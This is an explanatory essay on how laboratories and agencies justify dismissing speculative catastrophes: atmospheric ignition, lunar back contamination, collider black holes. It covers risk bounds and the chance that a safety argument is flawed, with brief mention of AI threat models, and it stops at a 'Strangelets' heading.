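# How institutions justify dismissing speculative catastrophes

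## The main cases, and what it means for a dismissal to hold up

Laboratories, space agencies and technology companies have several times had to decide whether to go ahead with work that someone said might cause an enormous disaster. The fears have included an atomic bomb that sets fire to the air, a particle collider that destroys the Earth, and a spacecraft that brings home an alien disease. These are *speculative catastrophes*, meaning that nobody has ever seen the mechanism at work and no record of past accidents gives its probability. Engineers usually learn how safe something is by running it and watching what goes wrong, but that method fails when the first accident could kill everyone. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a comparison of five such episodes by the research group AI Impacts, points out that a bad result with the atomic bomb would have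 left no survivors to observe it.

The institution therefore has to find its reason in advance. The reason it gives for taking no further action on a scenario is its *ground for dismissal*. The institution usually wants the work to proceed, and it often picks the people who assess the danger. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a safety review of its new collider in 2008, four of the five authors worked at CERN. That does not make the review wrong, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) warned that people who build a model with a desired answer in mind tend to reach that answer, and it applied this warning to protesters as well as advocates. The arguments need checking on their merits, regardless of who made them or how things turned out.

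### The cases

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very improbable, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a secret 1946 report in which Teller and two co-authors set out the case against ignition.

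NASA faced a biological version of the problem in July 1969, when Apollo 11 returned and nobody knew whether the Moon harbored microbes. The concern was *back contamination*, the release on Earth of organisms from another celestial body. The crew spent 21 days in isolation, starting when they closed the hatch on the lunar surface. According to NASA, the quarantines ended after Apollo 14, once microbial analysis of material from three missions had found no hazard.

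In July 1974, a group of biologists warned of possible hazards in their own field and asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, concluded in February 1975 that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976 (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*).

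The collider cases began in 1999, a year before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started smashing gold nuclei together. Press reports suggested that the collider might create a black hole, and the laboratory's director asked a group of physicists for a review. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, found no reason for delay. People had similar fears about CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), found no danger.

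The dispute over *gain-of-function research*, experiments that researchers expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, took its present form in 2011. Two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists and governments have argued since then about whether, and under what conditions, anyone should do such work.

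The risk of bringing back alien microbes, which Apollo raised, is harder to dismiss for Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting rock samples there since 2021 for a later mission to bring to Earth, and Mars is far more likely than the Moon to harbor microbes, according to Space.com's article *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*.

Advanced AI is the least settled case. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and AI developers and governments now have to choose which *threat models* deserve attention. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and with what result. The bomb physicists knew what they had to calculate, but AI Impacts observed in late 2023 that AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. In one survey, the median researcher put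 the chance of outcomes that bad at 5 to 10 percent.

### Expected loss, bounds and estimates

How much a small probability matters depends on the size of the loss. The usual way to combine the two is the *expected loss*, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. The physicist Adrian Kent worked through an example from RHIC. A group of physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. People accept personal risks of that size without a thought; an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack is comparable. But the loss in this case was everyone, then about 6 billion people, and

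2/100,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) concludes that an expected loss of 120 lives is far from reassuring, since no government would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The 120 is a probability-weighted average of two possible outcomes, one in which nobody died, which was by far the most likely, and one in which everyone did. Ord and colleagues treat the expected loss as a minimum, because anyone averse to risk will think a small chance of losing everyone is worse than the certain loss of 120 people, and because the figure leaves out all the people who would otherwise have lived later.

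The figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound on the probability, not a best guess at it, so the 120 deaths are an upper bound too. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal article, explains that if a bound of one in 10,000 is correct, the true risk may be anywhere from zero to one in 10,000. Physicists obtain such bounds from the survival of stars or moons, which should have vanished if the risk were higher than a certain value. A bound may therefore be loose because the evidence is thin, even if there is no danger.

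The atomic bomb project offers an example of an estimate, though a poor one. Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could find nothing in the physics that could produce such a number. Bethe, whom he approached through an intermediary in 2000, suspected that Compton had made it up on the spot.

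Critics who quote an upper bound on a risk as though it were the risk itself exaggerate the danger. Institutions can make the opposite mistake by offering a bound as reassurance without checking that it is low enough. Kent's test is whether the institution would still go ahead if it knew that the true risk equalled the bound. If it would not, it needs a further argument.

### Two ways to be wrong

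An institution commits a *false negative* when it dismisses a real danger, and a *false positive* when it acts on a danger that is not real. Law and policy often treat false negatives as worse. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) cites a 1980 case about the chemical benzene, in which the lead opinion of the US Supreme Court allowed a regulator to risk "error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection" when interpreting data on carcinogens.

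Precautions can do harm even when the danger turns out not to be real. Berg and colleagues acknowledged in their 1974 letter that the pause would postpone some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that the group had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data. On that view, a precaution can turn out to be unnecessary without having been a mistake. The same standard ought to apply to dismissals, which can be unreasonable even when they turn out to be correct.

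The record of past cases is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a mistaken dismissal of a threat that ended the world. Historians will therefore always find a perfect success rate for dismissals of such threats, whether the institutions were careful or reckless. False alarms can enter the record, since scientists who lost years of work to them can complain. Smaller disasters, including a pandemic that began in a laboratory, can also leave a record, so the biological cases are more informative in this respect than the collider cases.

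### Three tests of a dismissal

Saying that a dismissal held up can mean that its conclusion was right, that the institution's stated premises were consistent with what was learned later, or that the same reasoning would have revealed a real danger. A dismissal can hold up in one of these senses but not in another.

The dismissal of atmospheric ignition holds up well on its premises. The 1946 report had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so it used the physical size of the nuclei instead. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the real values. Fusion proved less likely than the report had assumed, as Wiescher and Langanke describe, so the error was on the safe side. However, the report came a year after the first explosion. At the time of the test, the physicists had Bethe's estimates but no data on the relevant reactions, so their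 decision had weaker support than the report, which later readers tend to credit.

RHIC's record is more mixed, because part of the published support for its safety failed even though the conclusion stood. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in one of the safety arguments. The argument counted the Earth's survival as evidence, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw in an argument pivotal to the collider's approval. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the calculation, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw affected only the astronomical evidence, which Jaffe and colleagues had described as secondary to their case from basic physics.

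Whether the reasoning would have caught a real danger is the hardest thing to judge, because it requires imagining how the same people would have applied the same methods to a genuine threat. A medical test that always comes back negative is right about every healthy patient, so the key question is whether the argument could have reached the opposite conclusion. The ignition calculation could have, because it compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that hot air radiates away. If the release had been larger, the same calculation would have indicated a runaway reaction.

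Even so, a calculation can account only for what people include in it. On March 1, 1954, designers from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues stress that experts made this mistake in a hard science, knowing the stakes. It is some reason to discount the ignition result, though not a large one, since an error of a factor of two or three in a bomb's yield falls far short of igniting the atmosphere.

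Apollo shows that the tests can give very different results. No lunar plague followed, and later analysis of the samples supports the view that there was nothing infectious to bring back. But the capsule vented its cabin air on the way down and the crew opened it in the Pacific, so the quarantine would probably have failed if there had been dangerous microbes aboard. The historian Dagomar Degroot concluded that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*).

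The world's survival bears only on whether a dismissal's conclusion was right, and it is weak evidence even of that. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views of an experiment: that it carries no risk, and that it has a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the Earth. If the experiment runs and nothing happens, the probability of the dangerous view falls from 50 percent to 0.45/0.95, or about 47 percent. A risk that no institution would knowingly accept remains almost as credible as before. More safe runs strengthen the evidence slowly. It takes about three million of them to show with 95 percent confidence, from safe runs alone, that the risk per run is below one in a million. As Tegmark and Bostrom point out, the evidence is weaker still where the feared disaster would have removed the observers.

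Confidence that a dismissal was correct has to come mostly from evidence other than survival, such as the Oak Ridge measurements and the examination of Moon rock. Survival is not evidence that the reasoning was good. If most feared catastrophes are not real, careless arguments for dismissing them will usually reach a true conclusion by luck, and an institution that judges its methods by results will keep using those arguments.

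### The grounds for dismissal

Institutions have used a fairly small set of reasons to dismiss speculative catastrophes. One is that the event is impossible under known theory, as physicists argued about a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. The *natural-exposure argument* is that the feared event has already happened many times in nature without harm, for example when cosmic rays strike the Moon. Some institutions appeal to an *acceptable-risk threshold*, a probability below which they see no need to reduce a risk further. To show that a disaster falls below the threshold, analysts may break it into a chain of unlikely steps and multiply their probabilities. Other institutions concede that the hazard may exist but argue that containment will hold. Courts, regulators and review panels have sometimes dismissed a scenario because it seemed too speculative to consider. AI companies have added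 the *inability argument*, which is that a system is safe because it lacks the skills needed to cause the harm.

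## Known physics rules it out, and the chance that the argument is wrong

The most complete reason for dismissing a catastrophe is that the laws of nature do not allow it. The argument is that the catastrophe depends on a particular mechanism, such as a fusion reaction that spreads through air, and established theory forbids that mechanism, so the catastrophe cannot happen and nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

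The first premise fails if another mechanism would cause the same disaster. The second fails if the theory is wrong, if it does not hold under the experiment's conditions, or if someone has applied it badly.

The word "established" also covers a wide range. In January 1978 a committee met in Berkeley, California, to consider whether the Bevalac, a particle accelerator, might create a superdense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. One member, T. D. Lee, had helped propose that such matter might exist. After a day and a half the committee agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not make it. To swallow the Earth, the matter would have had to be more stable than any known nucleus and also electrically neutral, because a positively charged lump would repel the nuclei it needed to absorb. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*,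 recalls that when the Bevalac's experiments began, a few years earlier, physicists knew too little about dense nuclear matter to rule such a state out. The committee seems to have relied at least partly on a judgment of what was likely.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller made a more careful version of the argument in their secret report of August 1946 on igniting the atmosphere. Nitrogen fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses, so they compared the rates of energy production and loss.

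The fragments produced by fusion carry its energy as motion, and they keep the air hot by colliding with surrounding nuclei. But some of the energy passes to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Hot air lets this radiation through, so the energy leaves the burning region. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* calls the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". The reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above 1.

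Without measurements of nitrogen fusion, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimates the danger wherever there is doubt. It assumes that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch, and that each reaction yields 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of usable energy. It also considers other fuels. Oxygen nuclei are more stable than nitrogen nuclei and would yield little energy. Hydrogen is scarce in ordinary air, but a great explosion at sea could raise clouds of steam, so the paper also examines reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen. Fragments from one fusion might set off further reactions in fresh nitrogen, but experiments with neutrons suggested that these were much rarer than the nitrogen fusion already assumed.

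On these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank quickly as the air got hotter, which the authors called the only disquieting feature of their result. For temperatures around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, they gave a margin of only about 2.5 in the main text and as low as about 1.6 in the abstract.

They had two reasons for not worrying much about that low point. First, it would be hard to reach. Fragments would fly out of a small pocket of hot air before giving up their energy, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of air 57 meters in radius. That would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive burned with perfect efficiency. Second, a larger fireball loses energy faster. Radiation leaving a large hot region is likely to hit electrons and take energy from them, and this extra loss would quench the reaction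 as it grew.

On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein draws attention to the report's ending, which he suspects most people who know the story have never read. The report left open a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but it also said that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was "highly desirable". The report itself thus identified weak points in both premises, since there might be another mechanism and the data were missing.

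Later accounts were more confident than the original paper, whose abstract claims only that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The Manhattan Project's official history, which Wellerstein quotes, held that "science and common sense" had assured that ignition was impossible. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* states that a nuclear bomb cannot produce the necessary temperatures and conditions.

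It is also unclear how much of this reasoning existed before the first test. Wellerstein thinks the wartime logic was probably similar, but he has seen only references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, not the report itself. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein notes that Teller had a motive to emphasize the earlier uncertainty, since it made the new certainty look better.

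### Three in a million, or simply impossible

The novelist Pearl Buck is the source of the story that Arthur Compton would have accepted a risk of up to three in a million, and that the calculated risk was just below that. She described their conversation in a 1959 magazine article. AI Impacts points out that Compton, who lived until 1962, never disputed the story.

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the warning that a nuclear bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe replied the next year: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

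Bethe was right about what the calculation produces. It compares two rates of energy flow, and the answer is a ratio. If losses exceed gains, the air does not burn in three tests out of a million or in any other number. But a probability can also express doubt about whether the calculation is correct, and someone who relied on other people's calculations could reasonably have had that doubt. Nothing in Buck's account shows that Compton meant the figure this way, and it would still have been a guess. The idea behind it is sound even so, and Bethe's answer leaves no room for it. (Whether three in a million would have been acceptable is a separate question, about thresholds.)

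Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised the same doubt in March 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode an atomic bomb underwater. Bridgman worked on high pressures and admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but he wrote to Bethe that even the best human intellect lacks the imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory. His doubt was about the people doing the calculation, so no result about nitrogen or water could resolve it. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. Wellerstein found no clear sign that it changed the tests, but wonders whether it prompted the 1946 report.

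### A missing reaction

Bridgman's worry came true on a smaller scale in 1954 with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. The bomb's designers had counted on lithium-6 to feed the fusion and treated lithium-7, another form of the metal, as inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too, producing more fuel. The designers knew the relevant theory well but had left out this reaction, which, according to Ord and colleagues, supplied most of the explosion's energy.

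Bravo released roughly two to four times the predicted energy, and the safety factor in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere fell to about 1.6 at its lowest. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had overlooked a reaction of comparable importance in hot air, the margin at the highest temperatures could have disappeared. Overestimating the reactions they considered gave only a little protection against any they might have missed. Their case was still stronger than the Bravo prediction, because they had searched deliberately for other reactions and because no bomb could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature.

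### How the case against black holes changed

The collider reviews show how the second premise, the one about theory, can give way while the conclusion stays where it was. A black hole forms when enough mass sits in a small enough space. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues measured how close the RHIC collider would come to this with the quantity

k = 2GM / Rc²,

where M is the mass, R is the size of the region that holds it, G is the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. At k = 1 the object is a black hole. They made the estimate as generous as they could, by imagining the whole energy of a collision packed into a region much smaller than a nucleus and by ignoring everything that would resist the collapse. They still got 10⁻²², a one preceded by 21 zeros after the decimal point. A second measure, for quantum effects of gravity, came to 10⁻³⁴. They thought it pointless to refine such numbers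 and wrote that for the foreseeable future, values anywhere near 1 were "a pipe dream".

The 1999 calculation had ruled out black holes at colliders for the foreseeable future, but work published about two years later called that into question. In 2001 the physicist Steven Giddings and a colleague, and independently Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, worked out what would follow if space had extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. In some theories of this kind, gravity becomes far stronger at very short distances, and Giddings suggested that the LHC might then make a black hole every second. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study of the LHC dispute, observes that the 1999 calculation had assumed that space has three dimensions. Hardly anyone would have thought to list that as an assumption. Even the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero, who was worried about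 other collider dangers, had written that simple and therefore reliable calculations ruled this one out.

The 1999 safety margin was enormous, but it gave no protection against an error in the theory used to calculate it. Such a margin covers only errors in the numbers that go into the calculation. If the theory gives the wrong strength for gravity, the margin is wrong too, however large it is.

CERN then needed a new argument for the LHC. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), the next safety panel accepted that black holes would form if the new theories were right, but held that they would evaporate almost at once. This argument relied on Stephen Hawking's 1974 prediction that quantum effects make black holes give off radiation and lose mass. Smaller black holes are hotter and shrink faster, so one made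 from colliding particles should vanish immediately. Nobody had observed this radiation. According to Johnson, the mathematician Adam Helfer questioned the assumptions behind the prediction in 2003, and in 2004 William Unruh, whose own work had helped persuade physicists of the effect, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed the point, since physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

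By 2008, Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, had calculated how fast a black hole would consume the Earth if one formed and did not evaporate. It would be so small that it would pass through solid rock almost without touching anything, since atoms are mostly empty space. Johnson recounts that the answer depended on the number of dimensions. With seven, including time, the Earth would last at least six billion years, about as long as it is likely to survive the Sun. With five, the lower limit was only 300,000 years, which did not reassure them. To address that case, they used astronomical evidence, arguing that such black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist.

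A critic can read this sequence as rationalization. Johnson finds that physicists have repeatedly presented an argument as beyond doubt, quietly abandoned it when someone exposed a weakness, and presented its replacement with the same conviction. Johnson also traces how the wording grew stronger as the 2008 work moved up through CERN, although the underlying calculation stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the official safety group found "no conceivable danger", and a policy committee then described the work as excluding any possibility of danger.

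The complaint about wording is fair, but the one about abandoned arguments goes too far. The 2008 safety report by Ellis and colleagues kept the earlier arguments and added to them. It still argued that the LHC could make no black holes if ordinary gravity holds, and that any it did make would decay. It also gave a second reason to expect decay, which does not depend on Hawking's work. A microscopic black hole should be able to turn back into the particles that collided to form it. The older arguments had become less certain but were still useful. The mistake in 1999 and 2003 was to treat a single theoretical argument as enough.

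Even the 2008 case had an unanswered objection. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a certain minimum size, and that nobody could predict how smaller ones would behave, because known physics breaks down at that scale. Giddings and Mangano replied to another part of Plaga's paper within three weeks, but not to this objection. The lack of a reply does not show that Plaga was right, but part of the dispute was about a scale that "established theory" did not cover.

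### Putting a number on a faulty argument

Ord and colleagues turned this kind of doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. A catastrophe must happen either in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it is not, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

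The probability of two things happening together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that rule to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. The overall probability of X also depends on how likely the argument is to be unsound, and how likely X would be in that case. The report cannot supply these probabilities, because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is mistaken.

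Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that the catastrophe would be very unlikely even then, and puts that at one in a thousand as well. The result is

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion, or zero, the answer would still have been about one in a million. Once a reported probability is far below the chance of a mistake, making it smaller still is hardly worth the effort. The formula also makes sense of the quarrel between Compton and Bethe: "simply impossible" is a claim about P(X|A), and it leaves the second term untouched.

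When the reported probability is one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in the argument moves the estimate almost entirely upward, because nearly any value that someone would assign after discovering a flaw is higher. The same reasoning would lower a reported probability close to 1. For ordinary risks, the extra uncertainty could push the probability down as easily as up.

A more serious difficulty is that P(X|not A) is a guess. It is how likely the catastrophe would seem to someone who no longer trusted this particular argument, and a flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the RHIC case, for instance, hardly changed the verdict. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, but they think this counts against the institution. Their example is a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC. With 6.5 billion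 people at risk, P(X|not A)P(not A) would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flawed argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They see no reason to assume a value that low without an argument for it.

A physicist could reply that there is such an argument, because most imaginable ways for the Earth to end do not happen, and a mechanism that needs new dimensions, long-lived black holes and rapid growth is improbable before anyone writes a safety report. That seems right, and it could lower the number a lot. But this judgment is separate from the one in the report and less precise than the physics, and an institution that relies on it should admit both points.

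### Theory, model and calculation

To get a better grip on P(A), Ord and colleagues split a scientific argument into three parts. The *theory* is the general science, such as Newton's account of gravity. The *model* applies it to the case at hand. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, someone has to decide which other planets to include and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters. The *calculation* is the working out. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

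P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose. Newton's theory is not exactly true, but it is adequate for predicting the paths of most asteroids. P(C) does not depend on the model, because a calculation can be correct or incorrect whether or not the model is any good.

All three kinds of failure have happened in careful work. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old was a failure of theory, since Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The 1999 argument about black holes can go in either category, depending on whether the number of dimensions belongs to the theory or to its application, and the boundary between the two is often blurred. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a simple calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial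 units and another was written for metric ones.

The RHIC review appears to contain a slip of this kind. Jaffe and colleagues reported k = 10⁻²² for a mass of 10⁴ GeV/c² in a region of 10⁻¹⁵ centimeters. Their own formula gives about 3 × 10⁻³³ for those values, so the printed figure seems to be too large by more than ten powers of ten. Kapusta gives a cross-check: a black hole with the energy of two colliding gold nuclei would have a radius of about 10⁻³⁴ femtometers (a femtometer is a millionth of a billionth of a meter), which also points to the smaller value. The error makes the danger look greater than it was, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion. But it shows that an arithmetical mistake that takes two minutes to check can get through a review this important, even one written by distinguished authors.

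How common are such failures? Nobody has good statistics for risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at related fields:

| What someone measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | about 6 in 100,000 |
| The same, if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Wrong doses in hospital drug charts | about 1 to 2 percent |
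| Faulty statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11 percent |
| Working spreadsheets with errors | about 88 percent |

One estimate, offered as a reasonable guess, is one mistake per thousand simple calculations. The longer an argument is, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. An influential study of strangelets, hypothetical particles that some feared colliders could produce, took about 30 steps to reach its bound of two in a billion per year on the chance of a disaster at RHIC. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the study's argument would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the bound.

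These rates are only loosely relevant. Biomedical papers differ from physics papers, and physicists assessing a possible catastrophe presumably check their work more carefully than people filling in drug charts. More importantly, most of the errors behind the larger figures are harmless, since a rounding mistake in a statistical table seldom reverses a finding. Someone who counts every slip as a flaw will get a high P(not A) in the formula, but must then choose a low P(X|not A), because most slips leave the conclusion standing. Someone who counts only fatal flaws can use a high P(X|not A), but then needs a much lower P(not A). Critics of an experiment should avoid using the high value for both, because that would exaggerate the danger.

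### Whether the formula makes every risk look hopeless

Some risks can be dismissed even though every argument has some chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues considered someone who fears that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it will not, but no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster. Failing to drop it is therefore just as likely to end the world, and the two fears cancel. A collider is different because its critics can describe a mechanism, however improbable.

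They also applied the doubt to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that a reader should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in the earlier example then becomes

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or one in 10 million, which is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

In practice, an institution can reduce the risk that remains if its argument is flawed by adding a second argument that does not share the first one's weakness. Suppose each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the flaws are independent, and the chance of catastrophe if every argument fails is one in a thousand. The chance that both arguments fail is then one in a million, so adding the second reduces the remaining risk from one in a million to one in a billion. Making the first argument more precise could not achieve this reduction.

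The 2008 case on black holes is built in this way, and Ord and colleagues praise it for that reason, although they did not think the safety report should be the last word. If Hawking was wrong and black holes last, there is a second argument. Most of these black holes would carry an electric charge, so the ones that cosmic rays produce would get stuck in the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. A black hole would have to lose its charge to avoid getting stuck, but Ellis and colleagues explain that the process that would remove the charge relies on much the same physics as Hawking's radiation. If the first argument fails, the second is therefore more likely to hold, which makes the two together stronger than if they were independent. The third argument, about slow growth and dense stars, covers the case where a black hole lasts and is also neutral.

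Formally independent reviews can still share a source of error, because people with the same training and the same employer may overlook the same thing. Johnson points out that Mangano helped write the main calculation and also sat on the mostly CERN-based group that relied on it. In 2000, Calogero proposed having a "blue team" assess the risk objectively and a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous. Ord and colleagues also recommend this.

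Several lines of evidence now support the conclusion that a nuclear explosion can't ignite the atmosphere. Measurements have shown that nitrogen is less reactive than the 1946 report assumed. Weapon designers found that it is hard to start a large fusion reaction with an atomic bomb even when they choose and arrange the fuel for that purpose. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory asked what it would take to make a planet burn. They ruled out a spreading nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they found that igniting the oceans would require 20 times the actual concentration of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, and an explosion of 20 million megatons, over a million times the yield of Castle Bravo. Wood was a protégé of Teller, so the work was not entirely independent, but an omission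 like the one at Bravo would be far too small to change the conclusion.

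## Nature has already run the experiment: cosmic rays and colliders

The natural-exposure argument is less vulnerable than a calculation to missed reactions and incomplete theories, because nobody has to know in advance what might go wrong. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking planets and stars for billions of years, some with much more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have destroyed some already.

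For a collider, the argument needs four premises:

1. The same kind of collision happens in nature.
2. It has happened there far more often than it will in the collider.
3. It happens there under conditions at least as dangerous as those in the laboratory.
4. If it had done harm, people would have noticed.

Even then, the result is only a bound. If N natural collisions have done no harm, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much more than 1/N. A collider that makes n collisions then has a total risk of no more than about n/N. (For 95 percent confidence, the bound is three times as high.)

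### Counting nature's collisions

The 2008 safety review by Ellis and colleagues compared the LHC's collisions with those of cosmic rays. Each proton in the LHC's two beams carries 7 trillion electron volts (TeV), so a head-on collision has 14 TeV available for making new particles. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary target, and most of its energy goes into driving the debris forward, so it needs about 100,000 TeV, or 10¹⁷ electron volts, to match the LHC. The most energetic cosmic rays on record carry about a thousand times that.

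Cosmic rays above the required energy hit each square centimeter of the Earth at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per second, or one every 600,000 years. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters, and its age of 4.5 billion years is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The total is

(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions.

Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in all. Dividing the number of comparable cosmic-ray collisions on Earth by that total gives about 175,000. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays striking Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs.

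The Earth's survival under cosmic rays, taken alone, limits the LHC's risk only to about one in 100,000. But the Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic-ray collisions there amount to a billion LHC programs. Including all the stars in the visible universe raises the total to about 10³¹, with another 30 trillion every second.

Those numbers measure how often the collisions happen. It is harder to establish that natural collisions are as dangerous as those in a collider, because their products move differently. In a collider, the momenta of the two beams cancel, so a new particle may end up almost at rest. A particle produced by a cosmic ray keeps moving at close to the speed of light. If such particles can do harm only by settling inside a planet, the Earth may have survived because all the natural ones escaped into space.

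How much this matters depends on the particle. Ellis and colleagues also considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that have a single magnetic pole and might break up protons. Monopoles would interact so strongly with matter that the Earth would stop even the fast ones, so the Earth's survival is good evidence against that danger. The same holds for electrically charged black holes. But a fragile particle might shatter before it came to rest, and a neutral black hole might pass straight through the Earth.

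### Strangelets

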